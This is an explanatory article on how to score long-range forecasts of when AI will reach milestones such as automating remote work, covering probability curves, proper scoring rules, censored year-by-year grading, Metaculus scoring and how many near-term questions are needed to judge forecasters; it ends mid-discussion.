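# Scoring long-range AI forecasts, and whether forecasters converge as deadlines approach

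## What a forecast of AI's arrival says, and why one outcome is hard to grade

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will first reach a milestone, meaning a specified ability such as doing every job that a person can do from a laptop. Survey researchers, forecasting websites, small research groups and the heads of AI companies all publish such forecasts, and their dates can differ by decades. People usually judge forecasters by checking their old forecasts, preferably hundreds of them, against what happened. That method does not work directly here, because the milestone will happen at most once and has not happened yet.

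Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, who has written on the subject for the research group Epoch AI, both took part in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate about when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. In a later comment there, Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose name for AI that can do roughly any mental work people can). In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, around 2045. They word their milestones slightly differently, but the gap of nearly two decades mostly reflects a real disagreement about when the same thing will happen. AI has not yet fully automated remote work, so nobody can mark either forecast right or wrong.

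### Reading a date forecast

A median is one point on the full forecast, a curve that gives, for every year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by the end of that year. Statisticians call this curve a cumulative distribution. It never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by one year has also arrived by every later year. Here are the curves of two invented forecasters, Ines and Tom, whose medians are exactly twenty years apart.

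| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 25% | 50% | 75% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Tom | 3% | 6% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The median is the year in which a row reaches 50%, which is 2030 for Ines and 2050 for Tom. The quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%. Ines puts half of her probability between the end of 2028 and the end of 2035, while Tom puts half of his between 2040 and 2075. Each row also shows the chance of arrival by a given deadline. By the end of 2035, it is 75% for Ines and 15% for Tom. Neither row has to reach 100%, since a forecaster may think the milestone will never arrive.

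The two disagree less sharply than their medians suggest. Tom gives 2035 about one chance in seven, and Ines leaves 15% for arrival after 2040 or never.

Groups often publish an average of their members' curves, which can mislead. Averaging Ines's and Tom's curves gives 45% by 2035 and 55% by 2040, so the joint median falls around 2037 or 2038, which is neither forecaster's own median.

### Who publishes dates, and for which milestone

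Few forecasters publish a whole curve. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking each for three points on the curve. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half saw three future years and supplied the probabilities. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

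The forecasts depended heavily on the form of the question. The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

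AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

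Metaculus is a website where members of the public make and revise forecasts. It scores the forecasts once a question resolves, meaning that someone has ruled on what happened under criteria written in advance. Its headline number, the Community Prediction, is a time-weighted median of everyone's forecasts, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' central year for the arrival of advanced AI as 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' central year was 2046, but their 90% interval ran from 2029 to 2097, so the two intervals mostly overlapped.

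The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Every month it asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for forecasts about AI.

A few authors at the AI Futures Project publish personal forecasts based partly on a model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. This is the probability for a single cutoff date, and the range covers differences among the authors. Company leaders tend to give only a year or a short span, in an essay or an interview, without probabilities.

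These sources forecast different milestones. HLMI covers every task, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The same authors also forecast an earlier stage, at which a company would rather keep the AIs that do its research than the best human researchers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term "powerful AI", which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traces to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The term means an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has the tools of a person working at a computer. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares fifteen forecasts under one definition and notes that some of them fit it only loosely.

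The AI Impacts surveys show how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. They also ask when machines will be able to take over every occupation, which sounds close to HLMI. In 2023 the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations; in the newest round, Portfolio reports, the years were 2042 and 2098. So dates from different sources may be decades apart even if the forecasters don't disagree. Definitions don't explain every difference, though. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

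### How a score works

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, can reward misreporting. Metaculus illustrates this with a forecaster who is asked whether a fair die will land on six and knows that the chance is about 17%. She can expect 0.72 points if she reports 17%, but 0.80 if she reports 5%, because the die lands on something else five times out of six and she then collects 0.95.

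A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes, and *strictly proper* if she expects a worse score from any other report. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a rule that marks forecasts right or wrong according to which side of 50% they fell on. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 51% expects the same score if she claims 99%.

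Three strictly proper rules cover nearly all the work on AI dates.

The **log score** is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. With the die, a report of 17% now has an expected score of −0.45, against −0.54 for 5% and about −0.5 for 30%. The log score penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses a further 2.3 if she is wrong. If she gives 0% to something that then happens, she scores minus infinity.

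The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2035, Ines scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06 and Tom scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72. If it does not, she scores 0.56 and he scores 0.02.

Both rules need adapting to score a forecast of a date. The log score can use the probability density at the actual date, which is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to that year. Ines puts 25% on the five years from 2031 to 2035, or about 5% a year, and Tom puts 1.8% a year on them. If AI arrived in 2033, she would score ln 0.05 = −3.0 and he would score ln 0.018 = −4.0. This rule gives no credit for near misses, so a forecaster with most of her probability on 2032 and 2034 and almost none on 2033 would score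 very badly. Metaculus limits the penalty by adding a small uniform amount to every density.

The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) does give credit for being close. If F(t) is the forecaster's probability of arrival by time t, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{arrived by t})² dt,

where the term in braces is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. As *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes, this is the Brier score for one deadline, summed over every possible deadline. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the log score to Good in 1952 and the CRPS to Matheson and Winkler in 1976, so none of this machinery is new or peculiar to AI.

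A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Checking this takes many questions. Out of ten independent events that each have a 70% chance, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time, so a calibrated forecaster can look overconfident by chance. Out of a hundred such events, fifty or fewer will almost never happen. A single event has an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%, so it can't show whether a 70% forecast was calibrated. Skill also requires more than calibration, since someone who answers every question with the long-run average will be calibrated but won't separate likely events from unlikely ones.

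### One milestone, one grade

Suppose the milestone arrives and we score Ines and Tom using the CRPS, where lower is better. To calculate the scores below, we joined the points in their table with straight lines, started both curves from zero at the end of 2026 and stopped at 2075.

| Milestone arrives at the end of | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| 2040 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| 2050 | 13.5 | 5.4 |

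Ines wins if the milestone arrives before late 2042, and Tom wins if it arrives later or not at all. The forecasts are the same in every row. We will see only one outcome, and it can favor the worse forecast. If Ines's curve gives the correct chance of each arrival date, Tom would still beat her about one time in seven. If Tom's curve is the correct one, Ines would beat him about three times in ten.

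Overconfidence makes a single outcome even harder to grade. Metaculus gives the example of an event with an 80% chance of happening, using a version of the log score in which a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. A forecaster who says 80% gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. One who says 99% gets +99 or −564. Over many such questions, the honest forecaster averages +28 and the overconfident one −34, but on any single question the overconfident forecaster has an 80% chance of scoring higher. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average, but a single milestone produces only one score per forecast.

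Asking about more milestones helps only somewhat, because their arrival dates are correlated. If AI progress is faster than expected, the milestones for remote work, AI research and expert-level performance will probably all arrive early, so ten questions about them will provide about as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

A forecast may also take decades to grade. If Ines is roughly right, people may know within a few years. But Tom's median is 2050, and he gives a one in four chance that the milestone will not have arrived by 2075, which is far too late for the grade to help anyone decide whose advice to take. Even when something does arrive, people may dispute whether it is the milestone. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as the first obstacle to assessing anyone's calibration on AGI, and add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may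 not carry over to long, fuzzy ones.

People who study forecasting have roughly four answers to this problem. Some would start scoring now, treating each year that passes without the milestone as an outcome to which every forecast had assigned a probability. Others would choose long-range forecasters by their record on questions that resolve within a few years. A third option is to score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts, in the hope that the best guess about what other careful people will say is close to the truth. Some critics think no score for such a distant, ill-defined event is worth having, and would have readers judge the reasoning instead.

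## Scoring a date forecast year by year before the event

A date forecast can be scored before the milestone arrives. Suppose Ines gives the milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and Tom gives it 3%. If 2028 ends without it, Ines gave that outcome 75% and Tom gave it 97%. Her log score is ln 0.75 = −0.29 and his is ln 0.97 = −0.03, so Tom is slightly ahead.

A date forecast can be scored before the event happens if the forecaster gives a probability curve over dates. The curve implies a probability that the event will happen in each year, and at the end of each year we can check whether it did.

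### From a curve to yearly hazards

The prediction for a single year is its *hazard*, the probability that the milestone arrives in that year if it has not arrived before. If F(k) is the forecast probability of arrival by the end of year k, then the hazard is

h(k) = [F(k) − F(k−1)] / [1 − F(k−1)],

which is the probability placed on the year, divided by the probability still unspent when the year begins. Hazards can rise even where the curve climbs steadily. Ines puts 5% on each year from 2031 to 2035, but her hazard is 10% in 2031, when half of her probability remains, and 17% in 2035, when only 30% does.

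For the milestone to arrive in year n, it has to fail to arrive in every earlier year and then arrive in that one. The chain rule of probability multiplies these steps together:

P(arrival in year n) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(n−1)] × h(n).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P(arrival in year n) = ln[1 − h(1)] + ln[1 − h(2)] + … + ln[1 − h(n−1)] + ln h(n).

The left side is the log score of the whole forecast. Each term on the right is the log score on a yes-or-no question about one year, which resolves by the end of that year. If the milestone hasn't arrived after n years, the terms so far add up to ln[1 − F(n)], the log of the probability the forecaster gave to a wait of more than n years.

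The sum holds for Ines's forecast. She gives 25% to the milestone arriving by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, she gives 33% to the next two years (25 points out of the remaining 75), and if it still hasn't arrived, 50% to the five years after that. If it arrives in that last window, her three scores are ln 0.75, ln 0.67 and ln 0.50, which add up to ln 0.25, or −1.39. A single grading at the end would give her the same score, because she originally gave that window 25%. Grading in steps only makes the first two scores available earlier, in 2028 and 2030.

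In *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks*, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) derive the same sum to train models that predict how long patients will live, and they credit it to Brown in 1975. The log score is convenient because its yearly pieces add up to the score of the whole curve, but other proper rules also work. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) notes that if one applies any proper rule to each step and adds up the results, the total is still proper.

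### Grading before the event has happened

Medical trials often end while some patients are still alive, so researchers know only that those patients will die after the trial's final date. Medical statisticians call such records *censored* and have dealt with them for decades. In the same way, every AI milestone that has not arrived is censored at today's date.

The log score adapts easily to grading before the event. If the milestone arrives at time t, before the grading date c, the forecaster gets ln f(t), where f is her probability density. If it has not arrived by c, she gets ln[1 − F(c)], where F(c) is the probability she gave to arrival by c. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this rule is proper as long as the grading date is independent of when the event happens. This is because a grading date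 merges all later arrivals into one outcome, "after c", and the rule is an ordinary log score on that shorter list of outcomes.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) generalize the idea in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. They cut off the forecast in the same way as the data, then apply any proper scoring rule. With a fixed grading date c, the CRPS keeps its usual formula, except that the integral stops at c.

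Other researchers had proposed a "survival-CRPS" that stops scoring at the grading date, c, if the event has not happened by then, but continues past c if it has. Rindt and colleagues point out that a forecaster can game this score by raising her cumulative probability to 100% at c. This adds no penalty if the event happens after c, and it removes the penalty for the period past c if the event happens earlier. In their constructed example, the true distribution scores 3.9 and a false one scores 1.6, where lower is better.

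Grading only the forecasts whose events have already happened can favor forecasters who predict dates that are too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, demonstrate this by simulating 10,000 products that last six months on average. Two of their forecasters have the same information, but one uses it correctly while the other systematically predicts failure too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. On those products alone, the forecaster with the early bias gets the better (lower) CRPS, 0.24 against 0.32. When Taggart and colleagues instead score every product at six months with the censored CRPS, the correct forecaster scores better, 0.23 against 0.28. Similarly, people who always name early dates will look good on a list of AI milestones that have already arrived, because the list leaves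 out the milestones they expected by now that haven't arrived.

The independence condition also matters for AI. A grading date set in advance is harmless, but a website would violate the condition if it withdrew a question about a benchmark because the newest systems had nearly solved the benchmark and people had lost interest. The question would then close just when arrival had become likely, and scoring it as "not yet" would favor forecasters who gave late dates.

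The usual censored versions of the log and Brier scores can reward a forecaster for understating the chance that an event will never happen. This can occur when some cases neither end nor reach a cut-off, and so drop out of the average (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022, *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*). Scoring every forecast on a fixed date avoids this problem, and Taggart and colleagues confirm that their method works for events that may never happen.

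Jonkers and colleagues prove that even a proper censored score can identify the correct curve only within the observed period, so two forecasters who agree through 2030 but disagree about later years will have identical scores at the end of 2030. The ranking can also depend on the grading date. In a simulation by Taggart and colleagues, where lower scores are better, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late beat a less-informed but unbiased one at six months (0.38 to 0.44) but lost at twelve (0.94 to 0.92). Both rankings are correct, because the first forecaster was more useful for decisions within about six months and the second for later ones.

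Taggart and colleagues also prove that medians and other quantiles can still be graded at a fixed cut-off, but an expected arrival date cannot. AI forecasters mostly publish medians, so most of their forecasts can be graded this way. But a median alone gives the grader very little information, because every median later than the grading date has to be treated as if it were that date. If nothing arrives by the end of 2035, a median of 2030 scores worse than one of 2045, but 2045 and 2050 tie, and they stay tied until 2045. Forecasters who want an early track record also have to publish probabilities for the next few years.

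### Two forecasters and one arrival

Two more invented forecasters, with simpler views, can help show how much a few years of this scoring reveals. Each year, if the milestone hasn't happened yet, A gives it a 30% chance of happening that year and B gives it 3%. A's median is therefore the second year and B's is the 23rd.

Forecaster A gives the milestone a 30% chance of arriving in each year, and forecaster B gives it 3%. If a year passes without the milestone, A scores ln 0.70 and B scores ln 0.97, so B gains ln(0.97/0.70) = 0.326 on A. If the milestone arrives, A scores ln 0.30 and B scores ln 0.03, so A gains ln(0.30/0.03) = 2.303 on B. One arrival therefore offsets about seven uneventful years, since 7 × 0.326 = 2.28. A leads by 0.02 if the milestone arrives after seven uneventful years, but trails by 0.31 if it arrives after eight.

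These differences are easier to read as *likelihood ratios*. Raising e to the power of the difference shows how many times more probability one forecaster assigned to the observed history than the other did.

| Uneventful years so far | If the milestone still has not arrived | If it arrives in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | A by 10 to 1 |
| 1 | B by 1.4 to 1 | A by 7.2 to 1 |
| 3 | B by 2.7 to 1 | A by 3.8 to 1 |
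| 5 | B by 5.1 to 1 | A by 2.0 to 1 |
| 7 | B by 9.8 to 1 | A by 1.02 to 1 |
| 8 | B by 13.6 to 1 | B by 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | B by 26 to 1 | B by 2.6 to 1 |

A and B nearly tie after seven uneventful years because, at the outset, they gave almost the same probability to an arrival in the eighth year (2.47% for A and 2.42% for B). A's probability was low because A gave only an 8% chance to seven uneventful years in a row, while B considered an arrival unlikely in any particular year.

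The likelihood ratio can favor A over B by at most 10 to 1, which happens if the milestone arrives at once. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) cites a rough yardstick from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested treating a value as plausible if its likelihood is at least one fifteenth of the maximum. By that standard, no arrival date would rule out B, and A could be ruled out only after nine years without the milestone.

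The scores of Ines and Tom, whose curves look more like those real forecasters publish, separate even more slowly. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, Tom leads by 1.9 to 1. If it still has not arrived, his lead grows to 3.4 to 1 by the end of 2035 but only 8.3 to 1 by 2075, because Ines had given a 3% chance to arrival after 2075 or never. If it arrives in 2033 instead, Ines leads by 2.8 to 1.

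Someone who checks the running score every January may worry that an unusual year will make it misleading. Ville's inequality limits that risk. As *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains, if one forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that a rival's likelihood ratio ever exceeds 1/α is at most α. So if A is right, B has at most a 10% chance of ever leading by more than 10 to 1. The exact figure here is 5.8%, the chance of eight uneventful years. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) quotes the statistician Richard Royall making a similar point, that strong evidence "cannot be misleading very often".

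A single milestone usually gives only weak evidence, which can be misleading. If B's forecast of 3% a year is correct, there is a 22% chance that the milestone will arrive within the first eight years, in which case A will finish with the better score.

A likelihood ratio also compares two curves for a single event, and does not measure general forecasting skill. Suppose a hundred people who know nothing about AI each toss a coin to choose between a 30% hazard and a 3% hazard. If the milestone arrives in the first year, about fifty of them will lead the other fifty by 10 to 1. A reckless forecaster who had said 90% would beat A's 30% by 3 to 1. The result is evidence that the hazard was high, and it should count when choosing between A's curve and B's. But it is very poor evidence that A will be right about the next event, because judging that requires a record on many separate questions.

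Weather forecasters have such records. Taggart and colleagues used the censored CRPS to compare two Australian systems that predict when a river will first pass its flood level. On more than 81% of the 665 forecast dates, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day window, yet one system still scored better, at 3.3 hours against 3.7 (p = 0.03). So a record made up mostly of non-events can distinguish two forecasters. But that took 665 forecast dates at eight locations, including some floods, whereas an AI milestone provides only one forecast a year to score and happens at most once.

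### How Metaculus scores a date question

Metaculus also divides a question into pieces of time, but it scores a person's standing forecast at each moment against the final outcome, then averages those scores over the life of the question. In its example, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster enters nothing on the first day, 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps it at 70% on the fourth, and raises it to 80% on the fifth. On the site's Baseline score, which gives a know-nothing forecast 0, she gets 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

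Averaging the daily scores rewards forecasters for being right early. When Metaculus introduced the averaging in *New scoring system* (2016), it said it wanted to reward players for holding a correct view for as long as possible, rather than for making a last-minute prediction. Forecasters get no interim grade, because every daily score depends on how the question resolves. On a question that runs to 2060, they may see no scores until then.

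A date question on Metaculus has a range, and the milestone may arrive after the range ends. Metaculus then has no forecast density at the true date, so it scores the total probability that the forecaster placed after the upper bound, as if the question had been "will it arrive after the upper bound?" This is the censored log score, ln[1 − F(c)], with the upper bound as c.

When a question resolves early, Metaculus sets every score to zero from the resolution until the scheduled close, and includes those zeros in the average. Forecasters who were right can therefore get tiny scores if a question resolves soon after it opens. The site's FAQ addresses complaints about this with the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve Yes on any day, but No only in 2030. If the site averaged only over the days before resolution, a forecaster could say nearly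 100% at first and lower the number later. An early landing would give her an excellent average, and without one, her few bad days at the start would count for little among years of sensible forecasts.

An older copy of the same FAQ calculates how the trick would change a forecaster's expected score. In its example, Alex has a 20% chance of losing his job after a review this week and, if he survives it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. An honest forecaster would give 24% this week and 5% afterwards, while one gaming the score would give 99% this week and 5% afterwards. If scores are averaged only up to the resolution, Metaculus calculates an expected score of +36 for the honest forecast and +68 for the gaming one. If the days after the resolution are included as zeros, the expected scores are +56 and +48. Metaculus explains that it treats each day as a separate question, so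 it has to fix each day's weight in advance. Averaging only up to the resolution would give the early days extra weight when the event comes early.

The zeros encourage honest forecasts, but on long-range questions they can make the published score almost meaningless. In Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), four people forecast when an AI would score at least 85% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by François Chollet. Their combined median was July 2026, with quartiles at June 2025 and March 2028. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, about a year and a half before the median and earlier than the lower quartile. The community's Baseline score was 0.4.

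That is close to the highest score anyone could have received on this question, though the best possible score is normally about 183. The question opened in July 2024 and was scheduled to close on the last day of 2199. It was live for 149 of some 64,000 days, so the zeros for the remaining days reduced every score by a factor of about 430, and a perfect forecaster would have received roughly 0.43. If the scheduled close had been the end of 2030, the maximum would have been about 12.

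The four forecasters could score near the ceiling without forecasting the date well, because the Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat spread over the whole range. Over 175 years, a flat spread puts little more than half a percent on each year, so almost any curve concentrated in the 2020s would beat it easily. With four forecasters, one outcome and a range that ran to 2199, we can learn almost nothing from the result about how well people can date AI milestones, except that this one came sooner than these four expected.

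### Objections to scoring early

Yearly scoring puts forecasters with short timelines behind until the milestone arrives. After one uneventful year, A has lost 0.36 points and B has lost 0.03, and the gap grows with each further uneventful year. In expectation, though, the rule favors whoever has the right hazard. If the hazard really is 30%, the expected change in the comparison over a year is 0.30 × 2.303 − 0.70 × 0.326, or 0.46 in A's favor. If it is 3%, the expected change is 0.25 in B's favor. Short timelines lose a little in most years and gain a lot in one, so even if A is right, A will be behind at the end of the first year 70% of the time and at the end of the third year 34% of the time. This is a good reason not to publish an annual ranking, and a better reason not to dismiss whoever is at the bottom of one. Readers are also more likely to make too much of "B first, A last" than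 of "B by 1.4 to 1".

Another difficulty is that uneventful years barely distinguish forecasters with long timelines. B gives a 3% annual hazard, for example, and another forecaster might give 2%. Each uneventful year separates their log scores by only ln(0.98/0.97) = 0.010, while an arrival would separate them by ln(0.03/0.02) = 0.405, so one arrival would carry as much evidence as about forty uneventful years. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), which develops a test for forecasts of rare extremes, makes the same point in its subtitle: "the number of exceedances is the sample size". Choe and Ramdas's method in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) keeps a running comparison of two forecasters valid whenever the reader stops to look, but it doesn't help much here. They tried it on baseball and weather, where new results keep coming in.

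"Not in the next five years" is a real prediction that could fail in any of those years, and B would lose 3.5 points at once if it did. Forecasters like B therefore deserve credit when those years pass without an arrival. But the credit is for the early part of the curve, and it can't show whether B's median of 23 years is better than one of 15 or 60.

Late updating is the most practical worry, since nearly all forecasters revise. Suppose C starts with B's 3% hazard and keeps it for seven uneventful years. At the start of the eighth, after some striking laboratory results, C raises it to 90%, and the milestone is reached that year. Scoring the forecast C held at the start of each year and adding up the scores gives −0.32. A and B, who never revised, score −3.70 and −3.72. C earned that score, and anyone who wanted a warning in the eighth year should have listened to C. But the score doesn't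 measure what C knew at the beginning, when C's forecast was identical to B's.

Many scoring systems fail to separate the two abilities. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the example of two people who both put 75% on an event that happens, one two days ahead and the other one day ahead. Forecasting tournaments that average the Brier score over the days when a person had a forecast standing would score them equally. Schuler and colleagues propose assigning the maximum penalty for each day without a forecast, which would discourage waiting, and giving more weight to errors made close to the event. The weights are harder to apply to an AI milestone, because nobody knows in advance which days will be close to it, and Metaculus's Moon example shows the danger of setting weights afterwards.

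A simpler remedy is to keep every forecast with its date and score the original curve separately from the revisions. The original curve also helps distinguish a revision from a change due only to the passing of time. Suppose Ines, whose median is 2030, reaches the end of that year without the milestone and announces a new median of 2035. The new median follows from her original curve, which put 25% on 2031 through 2035 and 25% on later years, so she hasn't revised her forecast.

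## Judging long-range forecasters by questions that resolve soon

Forecasters need more than a single milestone to build a track record, so they can be judged on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. Such questions include a model's benchmark score (its result on a fixed set of test problems), an AI company's revenue, and the length of task that AI can finish without help. If some people consistently forecast these things better than others do, it seems sensible to trust their dates for distant milestones too.

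Some readers already choose forecasters this way. FutureSearch says it would rather learn from the researchers on its chart of dates than from more famous names, because it thinks those researchers have the best track records.

A good argument for judging long-range forecasters by questions that resolve soon is that they often derive their distant dates from near-term trends. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used measurements of task length by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Anyone who misjudges how fast task length is growing will also get that date wrong. General habits such as revising promptly and avoiding overconfidence should also help at any range.

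The argument assumes that a forecaster's record on short-range questions reflects skill more than luck, and that this skill carries over to questions about the distant future.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the better one's mean Brier score is lower by 0.02. That difference is larger than it sounds, because it is roughly the gap between a forecaster who always knew the true probability and one who was always off by 14 percentage points.

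Luck can easily hide a difference in skill between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 60% and another gives it 75%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.06, so the second is ahead by 0.10. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.36 and 0.56, so the first is ahead by 0.20. The outcome of this one question therefore shifts the comparison by 0.30. If the event has even odds, the standard deviation of the difference in scores is 0.15.

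Averaging over n independent questions shrinks the standard deviation to 0.15/√n. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of questions needed is then

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02]² ≈ 440,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% power.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes nearly the same calculation for a contest in which AI programs try to beat the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The result is 348 questions, because the paper tests only whether a program is better than the market, which lowers the 1.96 to 1.645. The paper recommends at least 140 resolved predictions before ranking programs, and about 350 before claiming an edge smaller than 0.02.

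Both minimums look too low. With 140 predictions, their test would miss a real edge of 0.02 slightly more than half the time, and by their own formula, detecting an edge of 0.01 takes nearly 1,400 predictions. In their simulation of the contest, three programs whose forecasts drew on the true probabilities led the market by 0.003 to 0.005 after about 350 predictions, and none of those leads was statistically significant.

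AI forecasters rarely get close to 350 questions. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an eleven-question survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. At eleven questions a year, reaching 440 would take 40 years.

A reader who only has to choose between two forecasters can accept weaker evidence. With a true gap of 0.02, the better forecaster is ahead about 66% of the time after ten independent questions and 80% of the time after forty. So even a short record is some help in choosing, provided the questions are in fact independent.

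### Why forty questions may be worth only eight

The outcomes of short-range questions about AI are correlated, as are the arrival dates of milestones. In its review of the 2025 survey, Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. A better training method could raise all five scores and revenue in the same year.

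Statisticians handle this by calculating an effective number of questions,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between questions. What matters here is the correlation in the gap between the two forecasters' scores. The formula follows from the variance of an average: if every pair of questions has correlation r, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent questions. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 40/4.9, or about 8.

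| Questions about one year | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 440 | 440 | 19.2 | 9.8 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between questions is r, they are equivalent to at most 1/r independent questions, no matter how many someone writes. For a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10. With the equivalent of eight independent questions, the better forecaster will be ahead about 65% of the time, instead of the 80% expected if all the questions written were independent.

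The correlation is most harmful when a forecaster leans the same way on every question. In a simple example, fast and slow years are equally likely, and nobody can tell in advance which is coming. Every question is about whether AI will pass some threshold. AI passes 70% of the thresholds in a fast year and 30% in a slow one, so the right forecast for each question is 50%. Three people each pick one probability and give it for every question. Their average Brier scores are as follows.

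| Forecast for every question | Fast year | Slow year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Each year, the best forecaster comes second to whoever happened to lean the right way, even though the correlation between outcomes is only 0.16. If each year has enough questions to average out the remaining luck, the best forecaster ranks first overall about 63% of the time after five years and 89% after ten.

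2026 may be a year of this kind. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. In August, under even their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. People who gave high numbers for everything in 2026 may do well on many questions at once, mostly because they were right about the pace of AI development.

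### Getting more out of a short record

Weighting can stop similar questions from dominating the score. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who took the 2025 survey, lists its questions on the blog Planned Obsolescence: five about benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about public concern. If every question counts equally, benchmarks make up 45% of the score and revenue 9%. Averaging within each type, then across types, would give each type 25%. But then a fluke on the single revenue question would count as much as the results on all five benchmark questions. The organizers also have to fix the weights in advance, or they could pick weights that favor a particular forecaster.

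A question deserves extra weight if its answer ought to change people's long-range dates, and researchers have searched for such questions about 2030.

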